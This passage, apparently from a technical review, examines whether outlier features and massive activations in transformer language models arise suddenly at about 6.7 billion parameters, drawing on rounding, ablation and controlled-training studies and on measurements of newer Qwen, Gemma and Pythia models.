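The appendix gives enough detail to check, in part, whether the cut-off of 6 produced the jump.

In Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, the middle half of the values in the most common outlier dimension have magnitudes between 35 and 44. The corresponding range is 9 to 25 in Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model and 14 to 21 in GPT-J. Raising the cut-off from 6 to 30 would exclude most of these values in the two smaller models but few in the larger one, so the contrast would remain and might look sharper. In the previous section's invented example, by contrast, a slightly higher cut-off moved the transition to twice the size. A cut-off of 50 would also move the transition in Meta's models, to somewhere between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the middle half of the values runs from 45 to 63.

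The median magnitude across Meta's five models also shows a break, falling from 23 to 21 and then to 16 at 2.7 billion parameters, before jumping to 40 and 58 in the two larger models. So the cut-off of 6 probably didn't create the whole effect. However, these figures describe only the most common outlier dimension, and they don't show whether values in the unaffected layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter model were just under 6 or far below it.

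Rounding errors provide another check because they depend on the outliers but involve no cut-off. Dettmers and colleagues measured how much 8-bit rounding raised perplexity when each token's hidden state had its own scale. For Meta's five models, in order of size, the increases work out as 40, 6, 4, 6 and 32 per cent. The penalty is about the same at 6.7 billion parameters as at 1.3 billion, and rises sharply between 6.7 and 13 billion.

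A second rounding method, which shifts the scale to suit values that are all positive or all negative, also worked well at 6.7 billion parameters, where it raised perplexity by less than 1 per cent. At 13 billion, it raised perplexity by 8 per cent. The paper states that rounding begins to fail at the same point as the shift in outliers. In its table, however, the serious failure appears at a somewhat larger model size, which would make sense if the damage depends mainly on how large the outliers are and not on how many layers have them.

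Meta's smallest model, with 125 million parameters, already had some very large outliers. A quarter of the values in its most common outlier dimension were above 40 in magnitude. Such large outliers make rounding less accurate, which explains the model's 40 per cent penalty.

### Removing the outliers

Dettmers and colleagues also tested how the models performed without the outliers. They set the outlier dimensions to zero before the attention computation and recorded the largest attention weight at each token position, altering one layer at a time so that errors didn't build up. In a separate test, they let the altered hidden states pass through the rest of the network and measured perplexity.

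When the team removed the outlier dimensions, the average largest attention weight fell from about 40 to about 20 per cent, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent. That would raise a perplexity of 13.3 to between 93 and 146, leaving a model barely usable. When the team instead removed seven randomly chosen dimensions, the largest attention weight fell by at most 0.3 per cent and perplexity rose by 0.1 per cent.

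This is strong evidence that the networks depend on their outlier dimensions, but the control is not quite a fair match. It removed the same number of dimensions, but their values were much smaller. Ordinary dimensions mostly stay between −3.5 and 3.5, so setting a value of −40 to zero is a far bigger change than setting a typical value to zero. A better control would have changed other dimensions by the same total amount, or replaced each outlier with its average to remove only its variation.

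The attention results for individual models are more of a problem for the threshold. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the single outlier feature cut the largest attention weight from 45 to 19 per cent, a loss of 26 percentage points. In Meta's series, the losses were 8 points at 125 million parameters, 24 at 1.3 billion, 32 at 2.7 billion, 22 at 6.7 billion and 21 at 13 billion. Attention in these models therefore depended heavily on outliers well before the outliers reached every layer, and slightly less afterwards. This measure gives no sign that the network began to work in a new way at 6.7 billion parameters.

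### Dettmers's speculative account

The idea that small and large transformers differ in kind comes mainly from Dettmers's blog post accompanying the paper. He had tried two pitches for the work at a conference, one about saving memory and one about outliers changing how transformers function. He decided that people want rounding methods to work but don't want to hear about them, so he devoted most of the post to the outliers. He described the post as more speculative than the paper and told readers to be skeptical of some findings that had been too hard to verify robustly.

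Dettmers proposed that a transformer has two processing streams. One computes features that help explain the text, and the other removes features that are irrelevant in the current context. An outlier dimension could control this removal. Suppose it always contains −60 and an ordinary feature has the value 3. If the next matrix adds one tenth of the outlier to that feature, the result is −3, which a function that sets negative numbers to zero then erases. If the weight were zero instead of one tenth, the feature would stay at 3. Because the large value is always in the same place with the same sign, any layer's weights can use it. In his view, some layers in smaller models use different dimensions for this, and from 6.7 billion parameters all layers use the same one.

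He described several other changes at that point. Attention becomes sparse, concentrating almost entirely on a few tokens. The feed-forward layers become denser, meaning that more of their weights matter. Engineers could delete about 30 per cent of the weights without severe damage before the shift, but well under 5 per cent after it. He concluded that there are "two types of transformers" and that researchers should not generalise from one to the other.

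The paper's measurements don't support the claim about attention. The average largest attention weight was 45 per cent in Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent in GPT-J, but only 35 per cent at 6.7 billion and 37 per cent at 13 billion. Attention could still be sparse if several tokens shared the weight, but it was not more concentrated on a single token. The post gives no experiment that others could check to support its figures on feed-forward layers.

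*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) instead traces outliers to the softmax in attention, whose weights must sum to one. On this account, outliers act as hidden scaling factors that adjust attention to the context. Building an explicit scaling factor into the network eliminated the outliers and improved convergence during training. If this explanation is right, outliers are one solution to a quirk of the standard design, and their spread through the layers need not mean that the network has begun a new kind of computation.

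Dettmers's advice to other researchers also fits poorly with a strict division into two types. Because training models above the threshold is expensive, he suggested measuring outliers in models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and extrapolating to judge whether a new method would work beyond 6.7 billion. That can succeed only if small models contain useful information about large ones. He thought the same approach might reveal early signs of changes that would need more than 175 billion parameters to complete. He did not estimate how many such changes there might be or connect them with general intelligence, and by 2025 he was openly sceptical about the prospect of general intelligence.

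## Controlled training: is size the cause of outlier features?

The ten models behind the 6.7-billion-parameter result differed in data, design and training settings as well as in size. There is reason to doubt that size was the main influence, because two much larger models of almost the same size, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, respond very differently to rounding. Ordinary 8-bit rounding ruins OPT-175B's performance, while BLOOM-176B loses little performance even under a simple rounding method.

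Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tried to explain this contrast. OPT and BLOOM differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to help, so the team trained one design from scratch many times, varying its training settings in a controlled way.

### One design, many recipes

The main experiments used a GPT-style transformer with 6 billion parameters, which the team trained for up to 75,000 steps on web text. They varied four settings:

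- Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The strengths were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
- Gradient clipping, on or off. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and clipping scales it down when it is unusually steep.
- Dropout, which sets a random share of each block's outputs to zero during training. The shares were 0, 10, 40 and 80 per cent.
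- The 16-bit number format for most of the training arithmetic. The fp16 format uses 5 bits for a number's exponent and bf16 uses 8, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes but with less precision.

After training, the team rounded both the weights and the hidden states to 8 bits and compared average scores on eight benchmarks before and after rounding. The table shows the versions without dropout.

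| Weight decay | Clipping | Format | Change in score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | off | bf16 | −0.09% |
| 0.01 | off | bf16 | −0.26% |
| 0.001 | off | bf16 | −1.36% |
| 0.001 | on | bf16 | +0.41% |
| 0.1 | on | bf16 | +0.32% |
| 0.1 | on | fp16 | −0.76% |
| 0.01 | on | bf16 | +0.77% |
| 0.01 | on | fp16 | −1.73% |

Weak weight decay made rounding more harmful, but clipping cancelled this effect. Rounding did more harm to models trained in fp16 than to those trained in bf16, at both strengths of weight decay. It caused a loss of 0.27 per cent with 40 per cent dropout and 0.57 per cent with 80 per cent dropout. Before rounding, all the models except the one with 80 per cent dropout performed about equally well, so starting performance does not explain the differences among them.

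These effects are small and the data are noisy. Rounding discards information and shouldn't improve a model, so the apparent gains of up to 0.77 per cent indicate roughly how large the noise is. The two largest losses are outside that range, but about half of each came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The difference is clearer in a more direct measurement, the typical rounding error in the hidden states of a sample layer, which was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 version as in the bf16 version.

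The team then took the best recipe (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout, bf16) and fully trained models of four sizes with it:

| Parameters | Average score before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 59.36 | 58.85 |
| 6 billion | 72.67 | 72.18 |
| 13 billion | 72.83 | 72.59 |
| 52 billion | 77.31 | 77.39 |

According to the paper's introduction, rounding reduced the 52-billion-parameter model's performance by 0.26 per cent, but the results table shows a slight gain. Either way, any damage is negligible. OPT-66B, the OPT model nearest in size, lost about 42 per cent on three of the same benchmarks. With the best training recipe, rounding harms larger models no more than smaller ones, and possibly less.

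Ahmadian and colleagues also applied the 2022 rule for outlier features, with its cut-off of 6, and found none in any 6-billion-parameter version or in any of the fully trained models. They then lowered the cut-off to 4.2, the lowest value at which the 410-million-parameter model had exactly one. At this cut-off, the 6-billion-parameter version trained with fp16 and weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier features, which affected about two thirds of its layers and token positions. Every other version of that size had none. Changing the training settings at a fixed size therefore produced a pattern similar to the one Dettmers's team had attributed to increasing size.

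However, the number of outlier features did not reliably predict the damage from rounding. The version that lost 1.36 per cent had no outlier features, even at the lower cut-off.

### What part size still plays

Ahmadian and colleagues began with 410-million-parameter models and moved to 6 billion parameters because rounding did very little damage at the smaller size. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more in a large model than in a small one. Outliers may become possible as models grow, with the recipe determining whether they form.

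The experiments can't rule this out, because the team used only the best recipe at 13 and 52 billion parameters. They show that a good recipe avoids the problem at every size tried, but not whether the problem gets worse with size under a bad one. Testing that would require training models with both good and bad recipes at several sizes, which would take a lot of computing time. A single 52-billion-parameter model took about 20 days to train on 2,048 processor cores.

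The four settings also do not fully explain OPT's rounding error. OPT's model of about 6 billion parameters had 27.7 times the rounding error of the team's best model of similar size, a much larger gap than changing the number format produced. BLOOM's training used bf16 and OPT's used fp16, which fits the experiments, but some of the difference between the two models probably has other causes.

If outlier features need a minimum model size, it is far below 6 billion parameters. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained models with only 125 million parameters and rounded them to 8 bits. With a standard design and settings, rounding raised average perplexity from 16.0 to about 63. Outliers clearly can severely damage a small model, though the amount of damage isn't comparable with that in Ahmadian and colleagues' work,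 which used a different rounding method.

### Why a transformer forms enormous values

Training settings affect how large the outliers get but don't explain why a network forms them at all. The most likely reason is in the attention computation.

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word must still put its weight somewhere when there are none. Spreading that weight over unrelated tokens would add noise. In trained models, such a head instead gives most of its weight to a token with little relevant content, called an attention sink. This is usually the first token, because every later token in a left-to-right model can attend to it.

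Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, worked out how very large values help. A massive activation, in their definition, is a single number in one token's hidden state that is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the process runs as follows:

1. Layer 2 adds huge numbers to two feature dimensions of the first token, and usually of the first full stop or line break as well. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These numbers stay almost constant until layer 30.
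2. Before each attention block, normalisation divides a token's hidden state by its root-mean-square size. If two of the 4,096 entries are 2,500 and 1,500 and the others are near 0.2, that size is about 46. The entries become roughly 55, 33 and 0.004, and almost nothing remains of what the token originally was.
3. The block computes a key and a value from this nearly fixed list, so they are nearly fixed too. Heads can then learn queries that match the key by default. If the sink scores 1 and 999 other tokens each score −8, the sink gets 89 per cent of the weight.
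4. The head adds almost the same list of numbers to every token. This amounts to a constant, which carries no information about the text and which later layers can easily allow for.

Sun and colleagues confirmed that trained models depend on these constants. When they set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, and perplexity became too large to compute. When they replaced the same activations with their averages over many texts, accuracy and perplexity barely changed.

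If heads form sinks because they can't switch themselves off, giving them an off switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. They multiplied each head's output by factors between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

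A good control is a variant of the gate in which Qiu and colleagues restricted the factors to between 0.5 and 1, so that a head could reduce its output by up to half but never turn it off. First-token attention stayed at 45 per cent and the largest activation at 892. Most of the gate's effect on these two measures therefore comes from its ability to close.

### Outlier features and massive activations

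The 2022 rule does not detect most of the large values in this mechanism. An outlier feature is large at many tokens, while a massive activation occurs at very few, often just one. Sun and colleagues applied the rule and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

The definitions partly guarantee this lack of overlap. Sun and colleagues used texts of 4,096 tokens, and an outlier feature must have large values at more than 6 per cent of positions, or about 246 tokens. A massive activation at one or two tokens can't meet that requirement, however large it is. But a dimension could have met both definitions, with moderately large values throughout and an enormous one at the first token, so the lack of overlap is some evidence that outlier features and massive activations are separate phenomena.

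Common measurements can mix them up, though. He and colleagues avoided a cut-off by computing the root-mean-square value *s* of each feature dimension over all tokens, and then

*K* = average of *s*⁴ ÷ (average of *s*²)²

This quantity, a form of kurtosis, is 1 when all *d* dimensions are equally large and *d* when all but one are zero. If 4,095 dimensions have a root-mean-square value of 1 and the remaining one has 40, *K* is about 324. But a single massive activation of 2,560 in a text of 4,096 tokens also gives its dimension a root-mean-square value of about 40, even if that dimension is near zero for every other token. A fall in *K* alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost a dimension that was large across many tokens or a massive activation on one token.

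### Changing the optimiser and the normalisation

Attention alone doesn't explain why large values end up in single feature dimensions. A hidden state with one entry of 64 and zeros elsewhere has the same length as one with 4,096 entries of 1, and a rotation can turn one into the other. Most of a transformer's matrices could absorb such a rotation without changing the output. Something in training must therefore favour individual dimensions.

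The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that converts gradients into weight adjustments). Adam divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Because it treats every weight separately, its results depend on which axes the network uses. He et al. compared it with SOAP, an optimiser that makes the same kind of adjustment after rotating the weights into axes suited to the current gradients. Training a standard 125-million-parameter model with SOAP instead of Adam lowered *K* from 61 to 5 and perplexity after 8-bit rounding from 59 to 16.4.

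Normalisation also contributes. Simpler versions, including one with no adjustable parameters, did not prevent outliers, so the team removed normalisation. To compensate, they scaled down what each block adds to the hidden state and limited attention scores in another way. At 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, *K* averaged more than 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the altered one. The comparison covered only 6 billion tokens of training, but that was long enough for extreme outliers to form in the standard model.

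Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined both approaches in a much longer run, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. They made three changes:

- They replaced Adam with Muon for all the weights except the token tables. Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once and gives all its directions equal weight.
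- Their normalisation has one adjustable scale for the whole hidden state, where the usual kind has one per dimension.
- They added a matrix next to each token table to spread any large values over many dimensions.

Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for a standard model. In shorter runs on 100 billion tokens, Muon alone lowered it only to 1,575, and adding one of the other two changes to Muon still left it at 67 or 703. Only all three together removed the outliers. This result is more complicated than the one He and colleagues obtained with SOAP, perhaps because the optimisers and outlier measures differ.

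Changing the training objective can also reduce outliers. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier dimensions emerge early in pretraining, and that penalising them produced a 1-billion-parameter model that stayed competitive when quantized to 4 bits per number. *TWEO* (2026) attributes extreme outliers to training rather than to the input data, and reduced peak values from over 10,000 to under 20 by adding a term to the loss.

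### Do they share a cause?

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, discussed in the previous section, attributes both kinds of large value to softmax. Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that a head can give most tokens almost no weight only if their scores are extremely low, and that the network forms outliers while producing those scores.

Park and colleagues' model counts against this explanation. It had attention sinks but no outlier features or massive activations, so sinks are not sufficient to produce either. Experiments by He and colleagues, which tested Bondarenko's own remedy of a gate in the attention block, also count against it. With the original training settings, the gate lowered *K* from 26 to 4.5, but without dropout, *K* was 29 even with the gate. If softmax were the only cause, the gate should have lowered *K* in both setups.

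Researchers also disagree about how massive activations and sinks are related. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces both to one layer, where the first token's representation suddenly grows and becomes nearly identical across texts. It treats sinks as a consequence of this change. That fits the order observed in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), where massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

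But the order of events in standard models doesn't show that sinks need massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that certain changes to normalisation remove massive activations but leave sinks in place. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues gated only the values in the attention block, the largest activation fell to 125, while the first token kept 30 per cent of the attention.

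The most plausible reading is that softmax attention needs some way to do nothing, and massive activations usually provide it. Outlier features seem to result more from Adam and normalisation. This division is tentative because most of the experiments change several things at once, and few measure massive activations and outlier features separately.

### How a massive activation grows

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed these values through training. They trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and analysed saved copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion.

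Chance determines which feature dimensions become outliers. Three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. Within one run, the set of outlier dimensions stabilizes after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

Weight decay then limits the growth. Let *w* be the weights that write into the dimension, λ the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate and *g* the gradient after Adam's rescaling. Each training step changes the weights by

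*w* ← *w* − η(*g* + λ*w*)

The relative push that enlarges the weights *w* is *G* = −(*w*·*g*)/|*w*|². The weights grow while *G* exceeds the weight decay λ and stop growing when the two are equal. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling weight decay roughly halved the peak. This would follow if *G* were inversely proportional to the square of the activation's size. But McClendon and colleagues chose that exponent to fit the measured peaks, so the formula describes the data more than it explains them.

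The finding fits well with Ahmadian and colleagues' results. They varied weight decay by a factor of 100, which would change the peak by a factor of 10 if the relationship held in a 6-billion-parameter model. McClendon and colleagues also found that the raw gradients on large dimensions in Pythia were about a hundred times too small to offset weight decay, but were large enough after Adam rescaled them. This is further evidence that the optimiser keeps these values large.

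Large values may help during training. Yihong Chen, Zhouchen Lin and Quanming Yao proposed in 2026 that a sink accumulates gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. They suggested that a large hidden state dampens these gradients, because normalisation divides the gradient by the hidden state's size. McClendon and colleagues removed large dimensions one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the hidden state's size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as this account predicts.

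The ratio of the largest value to the median increases with parameter count, both in Pythia and in the researchers' own models, but they report no threshold. Longer training has a related effect at a fixed size. Early in the training of Pythia-410M, the large values form a continuous range, but by the end there is a 17-fold gap between the largest few and the rest. A difference in training length could therefore look like an effect of size. The researchers ran almost all their tests of cause and effect, though, on the 51-million-parameter model.

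### Whether altered models lose ability

Dettmers's team and Sun and colleagues both found that removing large values from a trained model ruins its performance. This shows only that the model came to rely on them. Researchers have to compare a standard model with one that never formed large values to learn whether a model needs them to perform well.

| Change | Model | Measure | Standard | Altered |
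|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation (He and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | Perplexity | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| SOAP optimiser (He and colleagues) | 125 million | Perplexity | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| Three changes (Park and colleagues) | 1.4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Average of ten benchmarks | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Output gate (Qiu and colleagues) | 15 billion, 2.5 billion active | Perplexity | 6.03 | 5.76 |
| | | MMLU, general knowledge | 58.8 | 60.8 |
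| | | GSM8K, school mathematics | 52.9 | 55.3 |

None of these models got noticeably worse. He and colleagues' altered model also had the same loss as the standard one at 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra adjustable key and value in each head, which gave the head a built-in sink. The model formed no massive activations and performed as well as the ordinary version.

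The improvements aren't evidence that outliers hold models back, because SOAP learns faster per step than Adam for other reasons, and a gate makes attention more flexible. But the gate's extra parameters don't explain its gain. A version that added only 1.6 million parameters did almost as well, and standard models with up to 400 million more parameters improved much less. According to Qiu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the gate.

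Some ways of suppressing large values slow learning or make models worse. When He and colleagues weakened Adam's weight-by-weight scaling at 7 billion parameters, outliers shrank but learning slowed considerably. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that eliminating sinks completely made models worse, while weakening them moderately helped. Qiu and colleagues' models lost nearly all of their sinks without harm, but they had a gate that did the same job. Heads seem to need some way to contribute nothing, although it need not involve large values.

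The direct comparisons stop at 7 billion parameters, or 15 billion counting those that are inactive for any given token. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model that has no outlier features as the 2022 rule defines them, but they did not train a version with outliers for comparison. Within the range of the direct comparisons, networks without the reorganisation reported at 6.7 billion parameters can be just as capable, so networks do not need it to gain ability.

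## The same measurements on models of 2024 to 2026

The controlled experiments imply that models with newer training recipes need not change at 6.7 billion parameters, and developers have since altered almost every part of the recipe. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) gave an early hint by comparing the effects of rounding on OPT, the Meta series behind much of the earlier research on rounding, with those on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. OPT deteriorated badly and was very sensitive to outliers, whereas the four newer models, all with at least 6.7 billion parameters, held up well and Mistral 7B was almost unaffected. But a model can tolerate rounding and still contain huge values, as Llama-2 7B does at its first token, so researchers have to measure the values directly.

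### Peak values in eight families

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activation magnitude anywhere in the network for 27 released versions of open models from eight families, including several generations of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Each model processed the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reference works. Because a single unusual text could determine the maximum, they repeated the measurement on random subsets of the texts for four of the models. The maximum typically varied by 10 per cent or less.

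This measure has no cut-off, so it avoids one weakness of the 2022 rule. However, a single maximum mostly reflects massive activations, and Chen and colleagues state that it is not a test for outlier features.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5 billion) | 13,248 (7 billion) | 30,848 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 14,208 (1.7 billion) | 17,664 (8 billion) | 35,328 (32 billion) |
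| Qwen3.5 | 122 (0.8 billion) | 956 (9 billion) | about 1,850 (27 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 2,992 (2 billion) | 1,656 (9 billion) | 157,696 (27 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 245,760 (4 billion) | | 696,320 (27 billion) |

The paper's main table gives lower figures for two of these models (22,144 for the largest Qwen2.5 and 167 for the largest Qwen3.5) because it shows only one representative layer per model. The higher values here come from the appendix. For the two smaller Qwen3 models, the Gemma 2 series, and the smaller Gemma 3, the figures here are from the representative layer, so the true peaks may be higher.

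### How fast the peaks grow

If the peak follows a power law, *C* · *N*^β, two models are enough to estimate β. From the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, size increases by a factor of 18.8 and the peak by a factor of 2.49, so β = ln 2.49 / ln 18.8 ≈ 0.31. This is close to a cube root, which would double the peak for a model eight times larger. For Qwen2.5, β is 0.44.

The growth is uneven. In Qwen3, β is only 0.14 between the first two sizes and 0.50 between the last two. In Qwen2.5, it is 0.33 and then 0.56. The versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions come much closer to a cube root. Their peaks are 7,968, 13,312 and 22,144, which gives a β of about 0.33 in both steps. The further training lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's peak in the late layers and left the large values in its middle layers almost unchanged. So the cube root seems to describe the middle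 layers of Qwen2.5 fairly well, but it isn't a general law, since β is about 0.8 in Qwen3.5.

Three widely spaced sizes are too few to show the shape of the curve, but they limit how large a jump it could contain. Between the first two sizes, the peak rises by 66 per cent in Qwen2.5 and 24 per cent in Qwen3. In Meta's older series, the median value of the most common outlier dimension rose by 150 per cent between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Either Qwen series could contain a jump that large only if the peak also fell somewhere in the same interval. The comparison is rough because the Qwen measure is a maximum and the Meta measure is a median.

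In the same data, a cut-off creates an apparent threshold. The usual definition of a massive activation requires a peak 1,000 times the median. Qwen2.5-1.5B falls short, at about 570 times, and Qwen2.5-7B passes, at about 2,650 times. A researcher who recorded only whether each model passed would report that massive activations appear somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, although the smaller model already has values near 8,000.

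### The leap in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 has the most abrupt change in the table. Its peak falls by almost half between 2 and 9 billion parameters and then rises 95-fold by 27 billion. If this were a phase shift, it would occur at a larger size than the one reported in 2022.

One reason to doubt that size caused the leap is that it coincides with a change in training method. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the developers trained the two smaller models to imitate the predictions of a larger model, but trained the largest Gemma 2 model on text in the ordinary way.

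Most of the increase also seems to be a change in overall scale. In the token with the peak, the median value is 1.5 in the 9-billion-parameter model and 122 in the 27-billion-parameter one, about 81 times as large. The peak grew only from about 1,100 to about 1,300 times the median. Normalisation divides out overall scale before each block, so a hidden state that is 80 times larger throughout can lead to much the same computation. However, the figures come from one layer in each model, and the choice of layer could explain some of the difference.

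In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues suspected that ordinary 16-bit training would become unstable beyond 6.7 billion parameters, because outliers could push numbers past fp16's upper limit of about 65,500. The peak in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is more than ten times that limit, but the limit does not apply to bf16.

### Large differences at the same size

Gemma 3's peak is about 375 times as large as Qwen3.5's when both models have 27 billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, a roughly 20-fold increase in size multiplies the peak by less than four. Who trained a model, and when, therefore predicts its peak much better than its size does.

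The peaks also do not move steadily in one direction from one model generation to the next. Alibaba's rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell about 19-fold in Qwen3.5, while Google's rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The output gate on attention that Alibaba adopted in Qwen3-Next may have caused the fall, but Chen and colleagues did not test any explanation.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of how 25 models represent words and grammar, provides an independent check on the differences between families. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which matches Chen and colleagues' figure. In Llama-3-8B, a model five times larger, the values stayed around 30 to 40. They recorded hidden states only at the words they were studying, so they may have missed a spike at the start of the text.

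Very small networks can have large peaks too. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports values of about 15,000 in ResNet18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters and no attention. That is slightly above the figure for Qwen3-1.7B, though the designs are too different to compare closely. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested small language models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for producing their answers. The models formed the familiar first-token outlier inside that channel, in a fixed dimension.

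The type of network also affects the peak. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block has many alternative parts, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this type, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Its peak is 1,512, 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). The mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5 peaks at 132, 14 times lower than its dense counterpart. The smaller number of active parameters doesn't explain the lower peaks, because Qwen3-1.7B has fewer still and peaks at 14,208.

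But both pairs come from Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its peak of 43,008 is higher than that of any Qwen model in the study. The low peaks may therefore result from how Alibaba builds its models as much as from the use of experts.

Longer training raises the peak even when size stays fixed. Chen and colleagues measured four saved copies of Ling-mini, a model from the Ling family:

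| Training tokens (trillions) | Peak |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7,648 |
| 10 | 9,024 |
| 15 | 9,600 |
| 20 | 10,240 |

This is a rise of 34 per cent. At Qwen3's average rate of growth, a model would have to be about 2.5 times larger to gain as much. Longer training can also concentrate the large values. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest feature dimensions of the attention sink in Pythia-410M made up 55 per cent of its squared length at training step 16,000 and 99 per cent at step 143,000.

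Chen and colleagues claim no causal mechanism for any of these contrasts, since each could reflect differences in training that the developers haven't disclosed.

### Nine sizes of one family

Pythia is the best series for isolating size because its developers trained all the models on the same text in the same order for the same number of steps. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) measured nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they divided the largest value in a layer by the layer's median and averaged the result over ten texts.

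The highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion. It rose steeply up to about 1 billion parameters, levelled off, and rose again beyond 6 billion. The power-law exponent β averages 0.73 up to 1.4 billion parameters and 0.14 between 1.4 and 12 billion. The clearest change is therefore a slowdown at around 1 billion parameters. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues concluded that massive activations emerge gradually with scale.

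The second rise begins close to the size reported in 2022, but the ratio is only 36 per cent higher at 12 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion. Most sizes in the series, including the largest ones, also have only one training run.

The shapes of the models could also contribute. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues looked for design features that predict the ratio a layer eventually settles at, and the strongest predictor was the number of attention heads per feature dimension. Fewer heads per dimension went with higher ratios. According to Pythia's published specifications, the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 32 heads for 2,560 dimensions, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 for 4,096. If this pattern holds, the smaller model should have an unusually low ratio for its size, which would help produce a plateau followed by a rise. This is only a possibility, because the pattern comes from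 the same nine models, whose design features mostly change with size.

A ratio can also rise even when the large values do not grow. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio of the peak to the median climb to about 400 while the peak was already falling, because the median was falling faster.

Fahradyan and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the median. They added up the three largest values at each token, averaged the sums over all tokens, and plotted the results for Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The largest values grew with model size in all three families, and they reported no break. They found large values at every token, not just the first, so their measure may be closer to outlier features than Chen and colleagues' maximum. But none of these studies of Pythia applied the 2022 rule.

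### A rerun of the 2022 rule

A researcher who writes as arb8020 did apply it, and published the results on a personal website, with open code. While training models to act as agents, arb8020 had noticed that Qwen3-8B seemed much smarter than Qwen3-4B, and wondered whether the shift in outliers was the reason.

The rerun kept the original limits on magnitude, layers and token positions. It covered 16 texts of 2,048 tokens each and took its measurements at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks. These are the results for the dense Qwen3 models, with layers and positions averaged over all the outliers in each model:

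| Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Outliers counted | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22.3 | 9,212 | 32.7% | 66.5% |
| 1.7 | 17.1 | 16,563 | 30.3% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 13.6 | 1,042 | 34.8% | 68.8% |
| 8 | 10.2 | 777 | 32.3% | 70.8% |
| 14 | 9.0 | 985 | 31.4% | 79.0% |

The share of affected layers stays between 30 and 35 per cent at every size and shows no trend with perplexity. This counts against both readings of the 2022 data, a sudden change with size and a gradual change with perplexity. This measure also shows no reorganisation between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models whose difference in ability had prompted the work.

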